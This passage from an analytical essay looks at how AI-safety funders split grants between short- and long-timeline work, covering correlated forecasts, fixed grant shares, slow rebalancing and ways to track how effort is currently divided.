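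Cotra has since written that she relies heavily on Greenblatt and on engineers at METR and Redwood Research. *Timelines to what* "basically" adopts Greenblatt's dates too, and a conversation with Greenblatt helped to move Kokotajlo's forecast in August 2025. If Greenblatt changed his mind, a funder's staff and several forecasters might follow within weeks, and an observer could wrongly think they had each changed their minds independently.

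Long-term work may already be losing funding this way. A supporter of reprogenetics, which would use reproductive technology to influence children's genes, says funders have said several times that AGI is coming too soon for the subject to matter. The supporter pointed out that a 90% chance of AGI within 20 years should lead to different decisions than a 40% chance. If all the funders in a field reason from the same short median timeline, they could drop such projects even though each still thinks a late arrival is quite possible.

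### Keeping the mix steady

The simplest protection is for a funder to reserve a fixed share of its grants, say a third, for work that needs at least five years, and to review that share only every few years. In the square-root example, fixed equal shares fall at most five points short of the best split. The loss would be greater if one date became nearly certain, so the funder would need a rule for changing the share before the next review, just as an institute that freezes a plan needs a rule for reopening it.

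Slow rebalancing allows some response to a scare. If the field moved at most ten percentage points of its effort a year, a scare that faded within a year would take Sprint's share from 44% to 54% and then back. Most of that movement could come from new grants and new recruits, so few people would have to abandon work in progress. But if the scare were justified, the field would need almost four years to reach 81%, and AI might arrive in three. Letting effort move quickly towards early dates and slowly back would avoid this delay, but a series of false alarms would gradually shift effort away from long-term work.

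Having several funders can help if they decide independently, but two funders who both take their timelines from Greenblatt offer much less protection. Cook and Corlouer assumed that Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, had supplied two-thirds of past spending on AI risk. If a funder that size put all its money into Sprint while the others kept splitting theirs equally, Sprint would have 83% of the total. A smaller funder could respond by backing the best projects the large one had just dropped, since they would then need funding.

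All of these remedies require some knowledge of how effort is currently divided between early and late arrival, and the only available evidence is people's impressions. Ord sees far more calls for work on very short timelines than on long ones. *Timelines to what* suggests that the field may not be far from the paper's adjusted shares, which put 44% on the years before 2029. One person who replied to Ord thought the field was hedging badly against early arrival, because so much research on problems other than alignment could only be useful if AI came late. These views are hard to compare because a safety test or a trained researcher may be useful at several dates. A funder could start by recording, for each grant, the first year it could make a difference and the last year it would be useful.
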